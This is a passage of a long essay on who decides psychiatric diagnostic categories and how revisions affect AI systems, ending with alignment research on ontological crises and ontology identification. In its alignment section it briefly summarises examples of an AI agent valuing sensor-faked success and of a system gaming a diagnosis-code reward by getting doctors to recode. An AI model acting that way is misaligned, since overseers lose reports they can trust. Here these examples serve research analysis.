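| Insurer | Its policy covers magnetic stimulation for severe depression | Which codes it pays for, and on what conditions |
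| Developer | The assistant asks about DSM-5 symptoms | The source, the edition and the permitted answers |
| Psychiatrist | The assistant's diagnosis is right | The diagnosis, within the codes available |
| The woman | Nothing | Her account of her symptoms |

The developer could switch the assistant to ICD-11 criteria fairly easily, but the insurer would still want an ICD-10-CM code. Although the insurer can't delete a code, it can make a diagnosis much less useful to a patient by refusing to pay for treatment. But federal rules stop health plans from restricting mental health care more than other care, and require them to define mental conditions by generally recognised standards, such as the current DSM or ICD.

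The woman could ask for a second opinion, but the second psychiatrist would probably use the same manual. For the man with low mood and hopelessness, the choice of manual would have determined whether he had depression, and nobody would have asked him which one to use.

### The plan for the next DSM

The American Psychiatric Association is reconsidering its part in choosing the classification. In January 2026 it published five papers by its Future DSM Strategic Committee, which it set up in 2024 under the psychiatrist Maria Oquendo. The association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) calls them a proposed roadmap, so they contain no new criteria for any disorder.

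Awais Aftab, the psychiatrist who wrote about value judgements in HiTOP, summarises the papers in Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026). A full assessment would cover four domains:

- context, including income, culture, development, other illnesses, daily functioning and quality of life
- biological factors, such as genes, brain scans and blood tests
- diagnoses, which could be as broad as "psychosis" if the clinician had little information
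- transdiagnostic features, meaning problems such as anxiety that occur across many disorders

The committee's example is a patient with prolonged grief disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and alcohol use disorder. The clinician would record these diagnoses and their severity, along with the patient's low income, threatened job, childhood abuse, irritable bowel syndrome, anxiety and overactive amygdala (a brain region involved in fear). The biological domain would be nearly empty for most patients, because only Alzheimer's disease has markers good enough for routine diagnosis.

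The committee wants to make functioning and quality of life essential parts of a diagnosis and to measure them separately. Two people who have stopped working may rate their lives very differently, depending on what they value. Recording these ratings would make one value judgement, the patient's own, easier to see. But someone would still have to decide how poorly a person must function before a clinician diagnoses a disorder.

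The committee also proposes a new name, the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*. Nitin Gogtay, one of its vice chairs, says on the American Psychiatric Association's *Mental Health Pathfinders* podcast that the manual no longer contains many statistics. The old name was out of date, but the new one could lead readers to think that every threshold rests on science alone.

The next edition would be mainly online, with regular updates instead of a new book every decade or so. The committee hasn't decided how often to update it. In January, the association had no strict timeline, according to WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*.

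Committee members have also promised patients a larger role. Tami Benton, a child psychiatrist on the committee, acknowledged that earlier editions had not included enough voices, according to the same NPR article, republished by WBHM. On the podcast, her colleagues describe focus groups with patients and caregivers, whose answers they will analyse systematically. KVIA, a Texas television station, reports a stronger commitment, under which people with a particular diagnosis will sit on the association's committees and help shape the descriptions. A patient with a vote could block a threshold that a focus group could only advise against.

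### Aftab's criticisms and events since January

Aftab welcomes much of the plan but calls the lack of a psychological domain "an inexcusable oversight". Clinicians choose a type of psychotherapy partly based on a patient's personality, relationships and habits of thought, but the proposed structure has no dedicated place for these.

Aftab's other main complaints concern value judgements more directly. The DSM defines a disorder as involving a "dysfunction" but doesn't define dysfunction. Aftab argues that in practice it means something is not doing what people ordinarily expect. He suggests that the association either say so openly or drop the word and accept that the manual covers many kinds of distress, impairment and harm to others that clinicians treat. Dropping the word would end the pretence that a factual test decides what belongs in the manual, though people would still argue about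 which kinds of distress to include.

Aftab also wants the association to explain its thresholds. Doctors set the threshold for high blood pressure to reduce heart disease, but it is unclear what most DSM thresholds are meant to achieve. Robert Spitzer said of the five symptoms required for depression that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much". The association reportedly set the threshold for prolonged grief at twelve months, longer than research supported, because it feared a public backlash. If the next DSM gave the reason for each threshold, a developer could at least show it to users.

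Another critic complains in *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) that the committee has largely overlooked the weak validity of existing diagnoses. That seems slightly unfair, since Oquendo acknowledges on the podcast that some diagnostic boundaries are arbitrary and hopes that research on biology and shared symptoms will improve them. But the committee has not explained what it would do with a diagnosis that failed a test of validity.

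The association held four sessions on the plan at its annual meeting in May. It had apparently settled on the new name by then, because Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) states that the manual "will be renamed". In June, Jonathan Alpert, the committee's other vice chair, was less definite about the contents. According to Psychiatric Times' *New Name, New Path for Psychiatry* (2026), the new edition may not be called DSM-6, and its chapters may stay the same or change.

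### Who can propose a change

A separate committee continues to revise DSM-5-TR. Anyone in the field can send it a proposal, and its experts assess the evidence. Aftab (2026) writes in *Postpartum Psychosis and Diagnostic Sclerosis* that prolonged grief disorder is the only category added since 2013. Aftab blames this on the heavy burden of evidence and how easily insiders can veto a proposal.

His example is postpartum psychosis, a rare and dangerous illness that begins soon after childbirth. A group of specialists has proposed making it a separate diagnosis among the bipolar disorders. They argue that it has a distinctive course, responds very well to lithium and electroconvulsive therapy, and carries a high risk of suicide and of the mother killing her baby. Under DSM-5-TR, clinicians must diagnose another disorder, such as bipolar disorder or brief psychosis, and add a note about when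 it began. In October, *Should Postpartum Psychosis Be Included in the DSM?* (Mirhom, 2026) still argued for the change.

Hardly anyone doubts that postpartum psychosis is harmful, so this dispute is mostly about evidence and where to put the category. Even so, an AI system limited to the names of DSM diagnoses could not name the illness. ICD-10-CM, the American edition of ICD-10, has had a code for it (F53.1) since 2018, so a system using that edition could name it.

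Anyone who registers on the WHO's maintenance website can propose a change to ICD-11 or comment on other proposals. Expert committees review the proposals, and the WHO decides. Governments have the final say over a whole new revision. Their representatives adopted ICD-11 in 2019 at the World Health Assembly, where each member state has one vote, and each country then chooses when to start using it. The US government announced in January 2026 that it had left the WHO, so it has given up its vote on future revisions of the ICD, although American hospitals still use a national version of its codes.

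SNOMED International is a non-profit organisation owned by its member countries, which pay fees. A hospital or software company usually sends a request for a new concept to its country's national release centre. The centre can pass the request to the international editors or add the concept to a national extension, which only that country needs to use. National extensions give a member country more freedom than it has under the DSM, but they also create more vocabularies to map.

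All three organisations take proposals from outsiders, but none gives patients a veto. The important difference is who can reject a proposal. For the DSM it is a professional association, for the ICD an international agency that answers to governments, and for SNOMED CT an organisation that answers to the countries that fund it.

### Industry payments to the DSM's authors

The people who revise the DSM may have a financial interest in the result, since a company can sell more of a drug if more people qualify for the diagnosis it treats. *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR* (Davis, Diianni and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2024) examined how many of them had received money from drug and device companies. Of the 168 people who had served on the panels or task force for DSM-5-TR, 92 were US-based physicians with records in Open Payments, a federal database of such payments. The researchers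 added up what each physician had received from 2016 through 2019, the year work on the revision began.

Of the 92 physicians, 55 (60%) had received payments, totalling $14.2 million. They included 53 of the 86 panel members but only two of the six task force members. The Hospitalist reports that the smallest individual total was just under $14 and the largest was $2.7 million, and that 71% of the money was for research. Nineteen physicians received a total of $1.8 million for services such as promotional speaking, a type of payment that medical ethicists consider especially worrying.

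The 60% figure therefore includes at least one person who received very little money in total. Still, every panel had at least one member with industry ties, and on six panels, including the one for bipolar disorders, more than 70% of members had them. The study could not cover the 76 people who were not in the database, and it didn't test whether the payments affected any decision.

The association replied that the panel chairs and the steering committee, which reviewed every proposed change, could have no more than $5,000 in industry income. All contributors had to disclose their interests to the association, and text by anyone with a worrying interest got an extra review. The association had published the disclosures for DSM-5 but did not do so this time. So "undisclosed" in the study's title means undisclosed to the public, and outsiders can't check how well the internal review worked.

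Publishing the disclosures might not be enough. *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* (Cosgrove and Krimsky, 2012) found that industry ties had not declined after the association introduced its disclosure policy for DSM-5. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (*PLoS Medicine* editors, 2012) reports that nearly 70% of the DSM-5 task force had such ties, compared with 57% for DSM-IV. It also raises the concern that disclosure can make bias worse. One possible reason is that people who have admitted a conflict feel freer to give slanted advice.

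Davis and colleagues recommend excluding people with conflicts of interest by default. If the association could find no independent expert on a subject, it could consult someone with industry ties, but that person could not decide on revisions or new disorders. This seems reasonable, because a committee can learn what an expert knows without giving that expert a vote.

Prolonged grief disorder suggests that money is not the only pressure. A drug company would presumably prefer a six-month threshold, which would make more people eligible for treatment, but if Aftab is right, the association chose twelve months because it feared public criticism. Allen Frances, who led the work on DSM-IV, told The Hospitalist that experts' attachment to the diagnoses they study is a bigger problem than money, because it makes them want to expand those diagnoses. He would give the final decision to a neutral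 board with many primary care doctors, who he says prescribe 80% of psychiatric drugs.

The committees were also narrow in gender and geography. Diianni, Davis and Piper (2025), in *Gender and geographic disparities among DSM-5-TR authors*, looked at 116 physicians who had worked on the revision. Of these, 30% were women, 44% came from three states, and 23 states had nobody. When a criterion depends on what is normal at work or in a family, a committee with little variety may not notice that its members share an assumption, though these figures don't show that any category is wrong.

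### Who owns the wording

The American Psychiatric Association also owns the copyright in the DSM. Its *Terms of Use* forbid putting its publications into generative AI or other machine-learning tools without written permission, and forbid adding its content to any information retrieval system. Its *Copyright Information* page reserves the rights to text mining and AI training.

These notices state what the association allows, but the law may allow more. Copyright protects the wording of the criteria, not the medical ideas in them, and a developer who has never agreed to the website's terms may not be bound by them. A hospital's lawyers may still prefer to avoid the question by buying a licence or choosing another classification. The WHO publishes ICD-11 free under a licence that lets people copy it with attribution but not distribute altered versions. SNOMED CT is free to use in member countries.

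Copyright could therefore affect a patient's diagnosis. If a small company can't afford a DSM licence and uses ICD-11 instead, its assistant will apply the six-month threshold for prolonged grief. A richer competitor with a licence might apply the twelve-month threshold. This effect is plausible but unmeasured, and researchers have still built several diagnostic systems and tests on DSM criteria.

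The restriction may do more harm to outside scrutiny. Suppose a researcher suspects that an insurer's model misapplies the criterion about "excessive guilt". The best test would be to give the model the exact criterion, vary the patient's story and publish the results with the wording. Under the association's terms, the researcher would need permission from the organisation that wrote the criterion. The researcher could paraphrase it, but then the insurer could blame any errors on the paraphrase.

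The association has reasonable grounds to want some control over the manual. It pays for the revisions and sells the manual, and a chatbot that misstated the criteria could harm patients and damage the association's reputation. A free licence for testing and research would protect most of its sales while letting outsiders check how models use the manual.

### Lock-in

A classification can be hard to replace even when most of its users dislike it. The philosopher Rachel Cooper argued in 2015 that this difficulty is one reason DSM-5 changed much less than its authors had planned. She compared classifications to physical infrastructure, where early choices shape what people build later and an inferior design can become "locked in" because so much depends on it.

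Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a better category for depression would be worth 5 units a year to each hospital and converting its software and records would cost 3. A hospital that switched alone would also lose 8, because insurers and other hospitals could no longer read its records easily. Its result would be:

*5 − 3 − 8 = −6*

If every hospital switched together, none would lose the 8, and each would gain 5 − 3 = 2. But no hospital has a reason to switch first.

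Insurance creates this problem because a payer needs the same codes from everyone. Research data create it too, since findings from people diagnosed under one definition may not apply to people diagnosed under another. American hospitals began using ICD-10 codes for insurance claims in October 2015, 25 years after the WHO approved ICD-10. Congress had postponed the change in 2014.

The effect may recur in the next DSM. Its planners expect clinicians to record the new broad diagnoses with existing codes such as "unspecified depressive disorder". This would avoid disruption, but Aftab worries that the new categories would inherit the low status of the old "unspecified" ones if their names also kept that word.

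Aftab thinks the DSM is less locked in than people suppose. Psychiatric research increasingly crosses diagnostic boundaries, the US drug regulator doesn't require companies to use DSM categories, and clinicians can bill with ICD codes alone. He is right that clinicians could do without the manual, but they would still depend on the ICD, which has the same problem. Unlike Cooper, he blames committees and their rules for the failure to add postpartum psychosis. Lock-in better explains why old categories survive than why the association won't add a new one that already has a billing code.

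### Does AI make revision harder?

How easily an AI system can adopt a revised classification depends on how it uses the classification. Suppose the association reduced the threshold for prolonged grief disorder from twelve months to six. In a rule-based program like Kim and Wang's, someone would have to change one number and test the change. A system that retrieves the current manual would need only the new text. But a model trained on past diagnoses has learned from thousands of records in which people who had been grieving for eight months were not diagnosed with the disorder. Its developer would have to relabel those records, and many wouldn't mention how long the person had grieved.

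AI could also make categories easier to revise. A language model could reread old clinical notes and apply the new criteria, which would take human coders years. That would work for a changed duration criterion if clinicians had recorded dates, but not for a new criterion that nobody had asked patients about. So van Oosterzee's prediction that AI will lock in existing categories is most convincing for models trained on labels. No study has yet measured whether AI makes categories easier or harder to change overall.

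Frequent updates to an online DSM would create a different problem, because hospitals would not all adopt them on the same day. Several versions are already in use. Of the 1,000 bereaved people in the earlier example, a hospital using DSM-5-TR would diagnose 50 and one using ICD-11 would diagnose 150. An analyst comparing two such hospitals might conclude that prolonged grief was three times as common in one city as in the other. A model trained on both sets of records might use the hospital's name as evidence of the disorder. Storing the edition and date with each diagnosis would let analysts find the cause of the difference, but they could combine the figures properly only if the records also showed how long each person's grief had lasted.

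### When a government changes the categories

Governments can act much faster than diagnostic committees. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to recognise only two sexes, to use the word "sex" instead of "gender", and to stop asking about gender identity on official forms. Janet Freilich and Aaron Kesselheim examined 232 federal health datasets that agencies had modified in the following weeks. They reported in *The Lancet* that agencies had substantially altered 114 of them, and had changed "gender" to "sex" in 106 of those. In most cases the agency had not noted the change.

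If a survey asked veterans for their gender and the column was later renamed "sex", a transgender woman who answered "female" would appear to have given her sex as female. A model trained on the renamed data would learn something false about her, and its developer would have no warning. People who agree with the president about sex and gender have the same reason to object, since the new heading misdescribes what the survey measured.

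### Who ought to decide

The usual argument for letting experts choose is that they know the most about how patients fare. A legislature couldn't judge whether postpartum psychosis responds to lithium. But knowing how patients fare doesn't make psychiatrists experts on how much stigma to accept in return for earlier treatment. Before 1973, psychiatrists had seen many more unhappy gay patients than the activists who disrupted their meetings had, yet most psychiatrists wrongly concluded that homosexuality was a mental disorder.

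Involving the people classified would help correct such mistakes. Alpert quotes the slogan "nothing about us without us", and patients know things about a diagnosis that clinicians don't, such as how it affects a job application. But patients disagree with one another. When the association revised its gender diagnosis, some transgender people wanted it removed and others feared losing their treatment. A committee can choose patients who already share its opinion. It may also overlook people outside the category, such as the healthy players whom a diagnosis of gaming disorder might have stigmatised.

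Democratic authority is a better basis for decisions about public money, because taxpayers pay for the treatment and can vote out a government that spends badly. But a majority may dislike the minority it is classifying. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia". The Soviet Union was not a democracy, but an elected government could misuse a diagnosis too. Professional independence gives some protection against such misuse.

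The remaining option is to let users choose. A researcher could use HiTOP, a clinic ICD-11 and an insurer the DSM, much as Wang's pluralism recommends. But the most powerful user may choose for everyone else. If an insurer can pick the manual for the father who has grieved for eight months, it has a financial reason to pick DSM-5-TR, under which he doesn't yet qualify for a diagnosis.

None of these is a good basis for the whole decision, but the work can be divided. Experts should estimate what happens to people on each side of a proposed threshold. Patients and others affected should have votes on the committee that weighs those outcomes, not just places in focus groups. An accountable public body should decide what insurance must cover and publish its reasons separately from the diagnosis. The father could then see whether he was refused treatment because experts expected him to recover,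 a committee feared calling grief an illness, or someone wanted to save money, and he would know whom to challenge.

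## Goals stated in categories that are later revised

Suppose a health service tells an AI system to reduce the number of people with a certain disorder, and a committee then revises the definition of that disorder. The instruction no longer has a clear meaning. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have worked on a similar problem since at least 2011, though mostly with examples from physics.

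### Two meanings of "ontology"

In alignment theory, an agent's ontology is the set of categories the agent uses to model the world. An ontology like SNOMED CT, by contrast, is a published document. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* describes such documents as intended to create shared meanings for symbols, so that machines and people can communicate. An agent's own ontology need not be shared or written down. A model trained on medical records may group patients by patterns that aren't named in any diagnostic manual, and its developers may not know what those patterns are. Further training can change these categories without anyone proposing or voting on the change.

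A goal that uses a published category depends on both kinds of ontology. For example, "Reduce the number of people with major depressive disorder" uses a category from the DSM, but the system has to find those people using its own model of the world. The goal can lose its meaning if either the DSM or the system's model changes. Alignment researchers have mainly studied changes in the model.

### De Blanc's corridor

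*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent with a utility function, which assigns each possible state of the world a number for how desirable it is. In de Blanc's example, the agent's goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model of physics replaces the agent's old model, the new one may not include atoms. The agent then faces an "ontological crisis", because it can't make plans until something translates its goal into the new model's terms.

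Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world rather than the agent's inputs, which the agent might manipulate. Similarly, a system rewarded for reducing the number of F32 codes in hospital records could succeed by persuading doctors to use a different code.

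De Blanc instead looks for a map, φ, from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. A new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another, so the map gives probabilities. The utility of a new state *s* is the average utility of the old states *t* that it maps to:

*U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)*

De Blanc chooses the map by requiring each model to simulate the other as well as possible. An agent that needs to predict what will happen if it moves left can work this out in the new model. It can also translate its current state into the old model, work out the move there, and translate the result back with a second map. If the maps are good, the two predictions will be close. De Blanc measures the gap between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger the worse one probability distribution approximates another. He adds up the gaps for every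 action in both directions, along with similar terms for what the agent's sensors will detect, and uses a program to search for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the centre cell of the new corridor with the two middle cells of the old one in almost equal probabilities, 0.503 and 0.496. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other cell got 0, which is what most people would expect.

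If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the new middle cell would have had a utility of about 0.5. That number would have come from the shape of the corridor, not from anyone's judgement that the middle cell was half as good as the second.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, it needs too much computation for large ones, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions never change.

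Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) add a more serious objection in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. Suppose, for example, that someone has tampered with the sensors so that an empty vault looks exactly like a full one. The map that best preserves predictions will match the empty vault with "full", when the correct match is "a vault whose sensors show that it is full". The agent would then value a faked success as much as a real one.

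### Model splintering

De Blanc's method always produces an answer, even when several translations are equally reasonable. In his 2020 post *technical model refinement formalism*, Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, gave a definition that identifies those cases.

Armstrong defines a model by its features (such as temperature), the environments it covers, and the probabilities it gives. A new model refines an old one if it covers all the same environments, perhaps in more detail, and predicts them at least as well. A reward function for the new model is a "refactoring" of the old reward function if it gives each new environment the same value that the old function gave the corresponding old environment. If there is no single natural refactoring, the new model has "splintered" the old reward function.

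In one of Armstrong's examples, a system learns to make people happy from cases in which all the happy people smile and nobody else does. The rules "count the smiles" and "count the happy people" fit these cases equally well, but they give different results when the system encounters shop assistants who smile because their employer requires it. Armstrong defines "natural" only loosely, in terms of simplicity, so people could disagree about whether a goal has splintered. But his definition at least shows that someone has a choice to make, which de Blanc's average can hide.

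Armstrong's idea fits the history of psychiatry well, although he doesn't apply it there. In the psychoanalysts' model, homosexuality and distress went together. Hooker's study showed that homosexuality could occur without distress, and psychiatrists had to decide which of the two they had been trying to treat.

### Ontology identification

To carry a goal over to a new model of the world, someone must first find what the goal refers to in that model. *Ontology identification*, a page on the alignment encyclopedia Arbital, explains the difficulty with an imaginary machine built to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others, and allow the machine to consider only theories in which atoms are the basic units of matter. When experiments show that atoms have nuclei, the machine can't adopt nuclear physics. The simplest explanation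 left is that it is inside a giant computer, made of indivisible atoms, that is simulating nuclear physics. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer and ignore the carbon in ours.

Christiano and colleagues study a version of the problem for machine learning. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action, and people choose the action with the best-looking footage. A thief could fool them by putting a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The system must have represented the theft somehow to predict the footage, so the researchers want to train a "reporter" that can answer "Is the diamond still there?"

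Two different kinds of reporter would give the same answers in training. A "direct translator" finds whatever in the system's model corresponds to the diamond and reports on that. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, and in those cases the trainers can't supply the right answer. In the worst case, the system's model contains nothing that obviously corresponds to a diamond.

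A human simulator resembles what van Oosterzee called expert mimicry in psychiatric models. If someone had asked a human simulator in 1970 whether a contented gay man had a mental disorder, it would have said yes, because his psychiatrist would have. But it isn't clear what a direct translator should have said, because the dispute was over what to call the facts of the man's life, not over a hidden fact that it could have reported.

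Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave such questions aside and consider only those whose answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. They describe model splintering as the "other half" of ontology identification. They think there is a good chance that unambiguous questions are enough for safety, because if it becomes unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. That argument is reasonable for catastrophes, but in psychiatry it is often unclear whether someone is healthy even when nothing has gone wrong.

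Christiano and colleagues discuss one disputed medical category, miasma, or bad air. Suppose an AI system knows that viruses cause flu, while the people supervising it blame miasma. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the system to tell its supervisors that miasma was present, because something real caused the pattern of illness they blame on miasma. If a terrorist had poisoned the guests, the system should not report miasma. They concede that working out the right answer is more a job for philosophy than for machine learning.

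### Work since 2025

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when a translation between two models is guaranteed to exist. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must satisfy "mediation", meaning that once its value is known, neither observation gives further information about the other. Alice is guaranteed to be able to work out her variable from Bob's, whatever Bob's is, only if hers also satisfies "redundancy", meaning that either observation alone is enough to determine it.

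Temperature is their standard example. If Alice measures two distant parts of a gas that has settled to an even temperature, she can learn the temperature from either part, and once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about one part from the details of the other. Redundancy is necessary because Bob's hidden variable could be a copy of the first observation or the second, and Alice can recover her variable in both cases only if each observation contains it. The result also holds approximately when the conditions are nearly met.

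Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss diagnosis, but their conditions help explain why some diagnoses would carry over to a new model better than others. Two accurate blood tests for syphilis come close to meeting both conditions. Either result shows whether the patient is infected, and if the tests' errors are independent, one result gives no further information about the other once the patient's infection status is known. Major depression seems to fail both conditions. Poor sleep alone doesn't show whether someone meets the criteria, and if network researchers are right that insomnia directly causes exhaustion, the two symptoms will remain correlated even among people who all have the diagnosis. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a goal about depression could be translated into every model that predicts symptoms equally well.

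*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) makes the more optimistic assumption that a linear function can turn a very capable AI model's features into human concepts, so that each concept is a weighted sum of features. It cites earlier studies that found many concepts represented this way. The translation should also reproduce a person's blind spots by leaving out whatever they can't recognise. Such a translation might help show what a psychiatrist in 1970 meant by "disorder", but it would also preserve his mistakes.

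### Disorder X, revised three ways

None of these writers applies the theory to revisions of a psychiatric manual, but an invented case shows how it would work. A health service tells a system to reduce the number of people with disorder X. The system's utility is minus the number of people in the service's region who have X, which is currently 100.

First, suppose the committee splits X into X1, which 60 of these people have, and X2, which the other 40 have. Most of the translation is easy. Everyone with X1 or X2 used to count as having X, so the system should count both groups. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends this as the default: if something we care about turns out to consist of something else, we should feel the same way about the new thing. But it allows for harder cases, such as people who valued "warmth" without distinguishing the heat of chilli peppers from that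 of a fire. Once they learned the difference, they might decide that they cared about only one.

The split also raises the question of how much a case of X1 should count relative to a case of X2. Suppose the system can provide 600 hours of therapy, and that a person with X1 needs 10 hours to recover and a person with X2 needs 30. If every case counts equally, the system should spend all the hours on X1 and treat 60 people. If X2 is five times as harmful as X1, it should spend them all on X2 and treat 20. The old goal counted every case equally, but the person who set it didn't know that there were two kinds to compare.

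Now suppose the committee replaces X with a severity score from 0 to 30, much as HiTOP replaces diagnoses with scales. Everyone who had X gets a score of at least 15, and everyone else gets a lower one. The old goal is then exactly equivalent to reducing the number of people who score 15 or more. But under that goal, lowering ten people's scores from 15 to 14 would count as ten successes, while lowering two people's scores from 28 to 16 would count as none.

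If the system tried to reduce the total score instead, the second result would be better, with a reduction of 24 points compared with 10. That goal seems closer to what the health service wanted, but it isn't a refactoring in Armstrong's sense because it gives different values to situations that the old model treated as the same. The exact translation keeps the cut-off that the committee abolished, and improving on it requires somebody to judge how much each point on the scale matters.

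Finally, suppose that the committee removes X because it should never have been a disorder, as the American Psychiatric Association did with homosexuality. The people and the predictions about them stay the same, including predictions of who would have received the old diagnosis. A good map will therefore identify all 100, and the system will keep trying to reduce their number. Because the goal was wrong from the start, a more accurate map only makes the system better at pursuing it.

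The system could instead follow the new manual literally. Since nobody would have X any more, it would report complete success as soon as the manual changed. This is less dangerous, but the report would be absurd, and the system would no longer have any reason to help those of the 100 who were unhappy.

The health service wanted fewer people to have X because it believed X was bad for them, and the removal takes away that reason. Some of the 100 may still be distressed, perhaps because of how other people treat them. Helping them would be a good goal, but a new one, because under the old goal anyone with X counted as a failure, even if they were content.

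Removing X from the classification is almost the opposite of discovering that miasma does not exist. When people stopped believing in miasma, they still wanted to prevent the illnesses they had blamed on it, so they could target viruses instead. After X is removed, the people with X still exist, but there is no longer any reason to want fewer of them.

Some revisions rename a category and also drop a judgement that the old name carried. When DSM-5 replaced "gender identity disorder" with "gender dysphoria", it kept the goal of relieving distress but no longer implied that the identity was itself the problem. An AI system that treated the two names as synonyms would not reflect that change in judgement.

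### Do preserved predictions preserve values?

There is a good case that a map that preserves predictions usually preserves values too. A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *which values are stable under ontology* argues that changes of ontology don't harm our values. People didn't stop caring about one another when they learned that human beings are collections of atoms.

Arbital makes a similar argument about heat. People who value warmth for its own sake might discover that heat is only the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because there is "really" no heat, or they could go on enjoying warm summers. As Arbital points out, physics doesn't require them to despair. Anyone who says that only a more fundamental kind of heat would be worth having is making a value judgement.

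This argument is stronger if the predictions are complete. If two states match in everything, including how people feel, how long they live and what they think of their lives, it is hard to see how one could be better than the other. But this shows only that the two states deserve the same value, not that the old model gave the right one.

The old goal may also not cover some cases. In Arbital's example of a machine built to make diamonds, adding neutrons to the machine's model of physics raises the question of whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. It forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Even if the machine could predict everything about carbon-14, that wouldn't settle whether it should make diamonds out of it. Arbital compares this with asking how much to care about chimpanzees, whose brains have many of the same parts as ours. Redefining "person" in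 terms of brain parts would settle that question without anyone having discussed it. In the same way, a committee that splits or merges diagnoses settles which patients on the boundary still count as having a disorder, such as those who stood to lose their autism diagnosis under DSM-5.

Researchers hope to teach a system to translate concepts by training it on people's answers to factual questions. *implications of automated ontology identification* argues that if correct translation requires an understanding of human values, the training data can't have supplied it, because the researchers deliberately kept to factual questions. One reply in the same discussion is that the method assumes a true boundary exists and gets closer to it at each step. Such a boundary existed for general paresis, but probably not for grief, where one committee set the threshold at six months and another at twelve.

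*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) treats a map between two world models as a design problem, in which the designer has to decide what to preserve, which includes deciding how serious each kind of error is. This seems right for diagnosis, where the best threshold depends on how harmful a missed diagnosis is compared with a false one.

Disorder X is the clearest counterexample, because its removal should change the system's goal without changing any prediction. A defender could rightly reply that real removals do involve better predictions, such as those Hooker's results made possible, and that a system that updated its predictions might have detected that its goal was doing little good. But Socarides objected to homosexuality itself, so he could have accepted all of Hooker's results and still called it a disorder. A system given his goal would have had no prediction to correct.

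## How a system should reason with a disputed category

The father whose wife died eight months ago might ask a chatbot whether he has a disorder. He longs for her every day, avoids her friends and has stopped working. He has passed the six-month threshold in ICD-11 but not the twelve-month threshold in DSM-5-TR, so looking up the criteria won't settle what the chatbot should tell him. The chatbot first has to work out what people disagree about.

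### Facts, words and values

Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as how likely a man in his state is to recover without help and whether therapy would speed his recovery. Follow-up studies can answer these questions, so a system should report the evidence and how uncertain it is rather than treat them as matters of opinion.

Another part of the disagreement is about how to use a word. Aftab's *You Aren't In The DSM* describes a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists watched videotaped interviews with eight patients. For some patients, most of the Americans diagnosed schizophrenia, while most of the British diagnosed manic-depressive illness, a personality disorder or a neurotic illness. They had all seen the same tapes, so the most likely explanation is that the Americans used "schizophrenia" more broadly. A system can clear up a disagreement like this by giving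 both definitions.

People who agree about the father's chances of recovery and about what each manual requires may still disagree, because their values differ, about whether medicine should treat grief like his. A system can explain which value judgement leads to which answer, but it can't determine which judgement is right by gathering more data.

People often argue about values by arguing about words, which makes the two kinds of dispute hard to separate. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this "metalinguistic negotiation". They start from an old example in which a missionary calls meek people "good" and the inhabitants of an island apply the word to fierce ones. The philosopher R. M. Hare concluded that both sides must mean the same thing by "good", since otherwise they wouldn't really be disagreeing. Plunkett and Sundell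 reply that people can mean different things by a word and still disagree, because each is pressing the other to use it in a certain way.

Suppose a psychiatrist says that the father has a disorder, and his sister answers, "No, he's grieving." Both may know both manuals well. Each uses "disorder" as she thinks people ought to use it, because the word affects whether he gets treatment, sick pay and sympathy. An assistant that told them they simply had different definitions would be right that the definitions differ, but it would miss that they are arguing about which one people should use.

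Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can’t Do*, objects that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The father's case supports the claim that they aren't necessary, since the psychiatrist and the sister could stop using the word "disorder" and still disagree about whether an insurer should pay for his therapy. Two editors who care only about clarity might argue over whether to call a condition "prolonged" or "persistent", which suggests that such negotiations aren't sufficient either. Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some value disputes are metalinguistic, but thinks Plunkett and Sundell are wrong to base the best use of a word on the social role it already has. He distinguishes a core meaning, which speakers share so that they can coordinate, from a deeper meaning that they may dispute.

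Without settling this debate, a system can use a test that the philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 2011, which is to ban the disputed word and see what disagreement remains. If the psychiatrist and the sister then have nothing to argue about, their dispute was only verbal. If they still disagree, the system can ask whether any observation would settle the matter. "He'll be back at work by spring" is a factual claim, while "he deserves paid leave" is at least partly a value judgement. Most real disputes are partly verbal, partly factual and partly about values, so it makes more sense to sort the claims one by one than to label the whole dispute.

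### Deferring to the official manual

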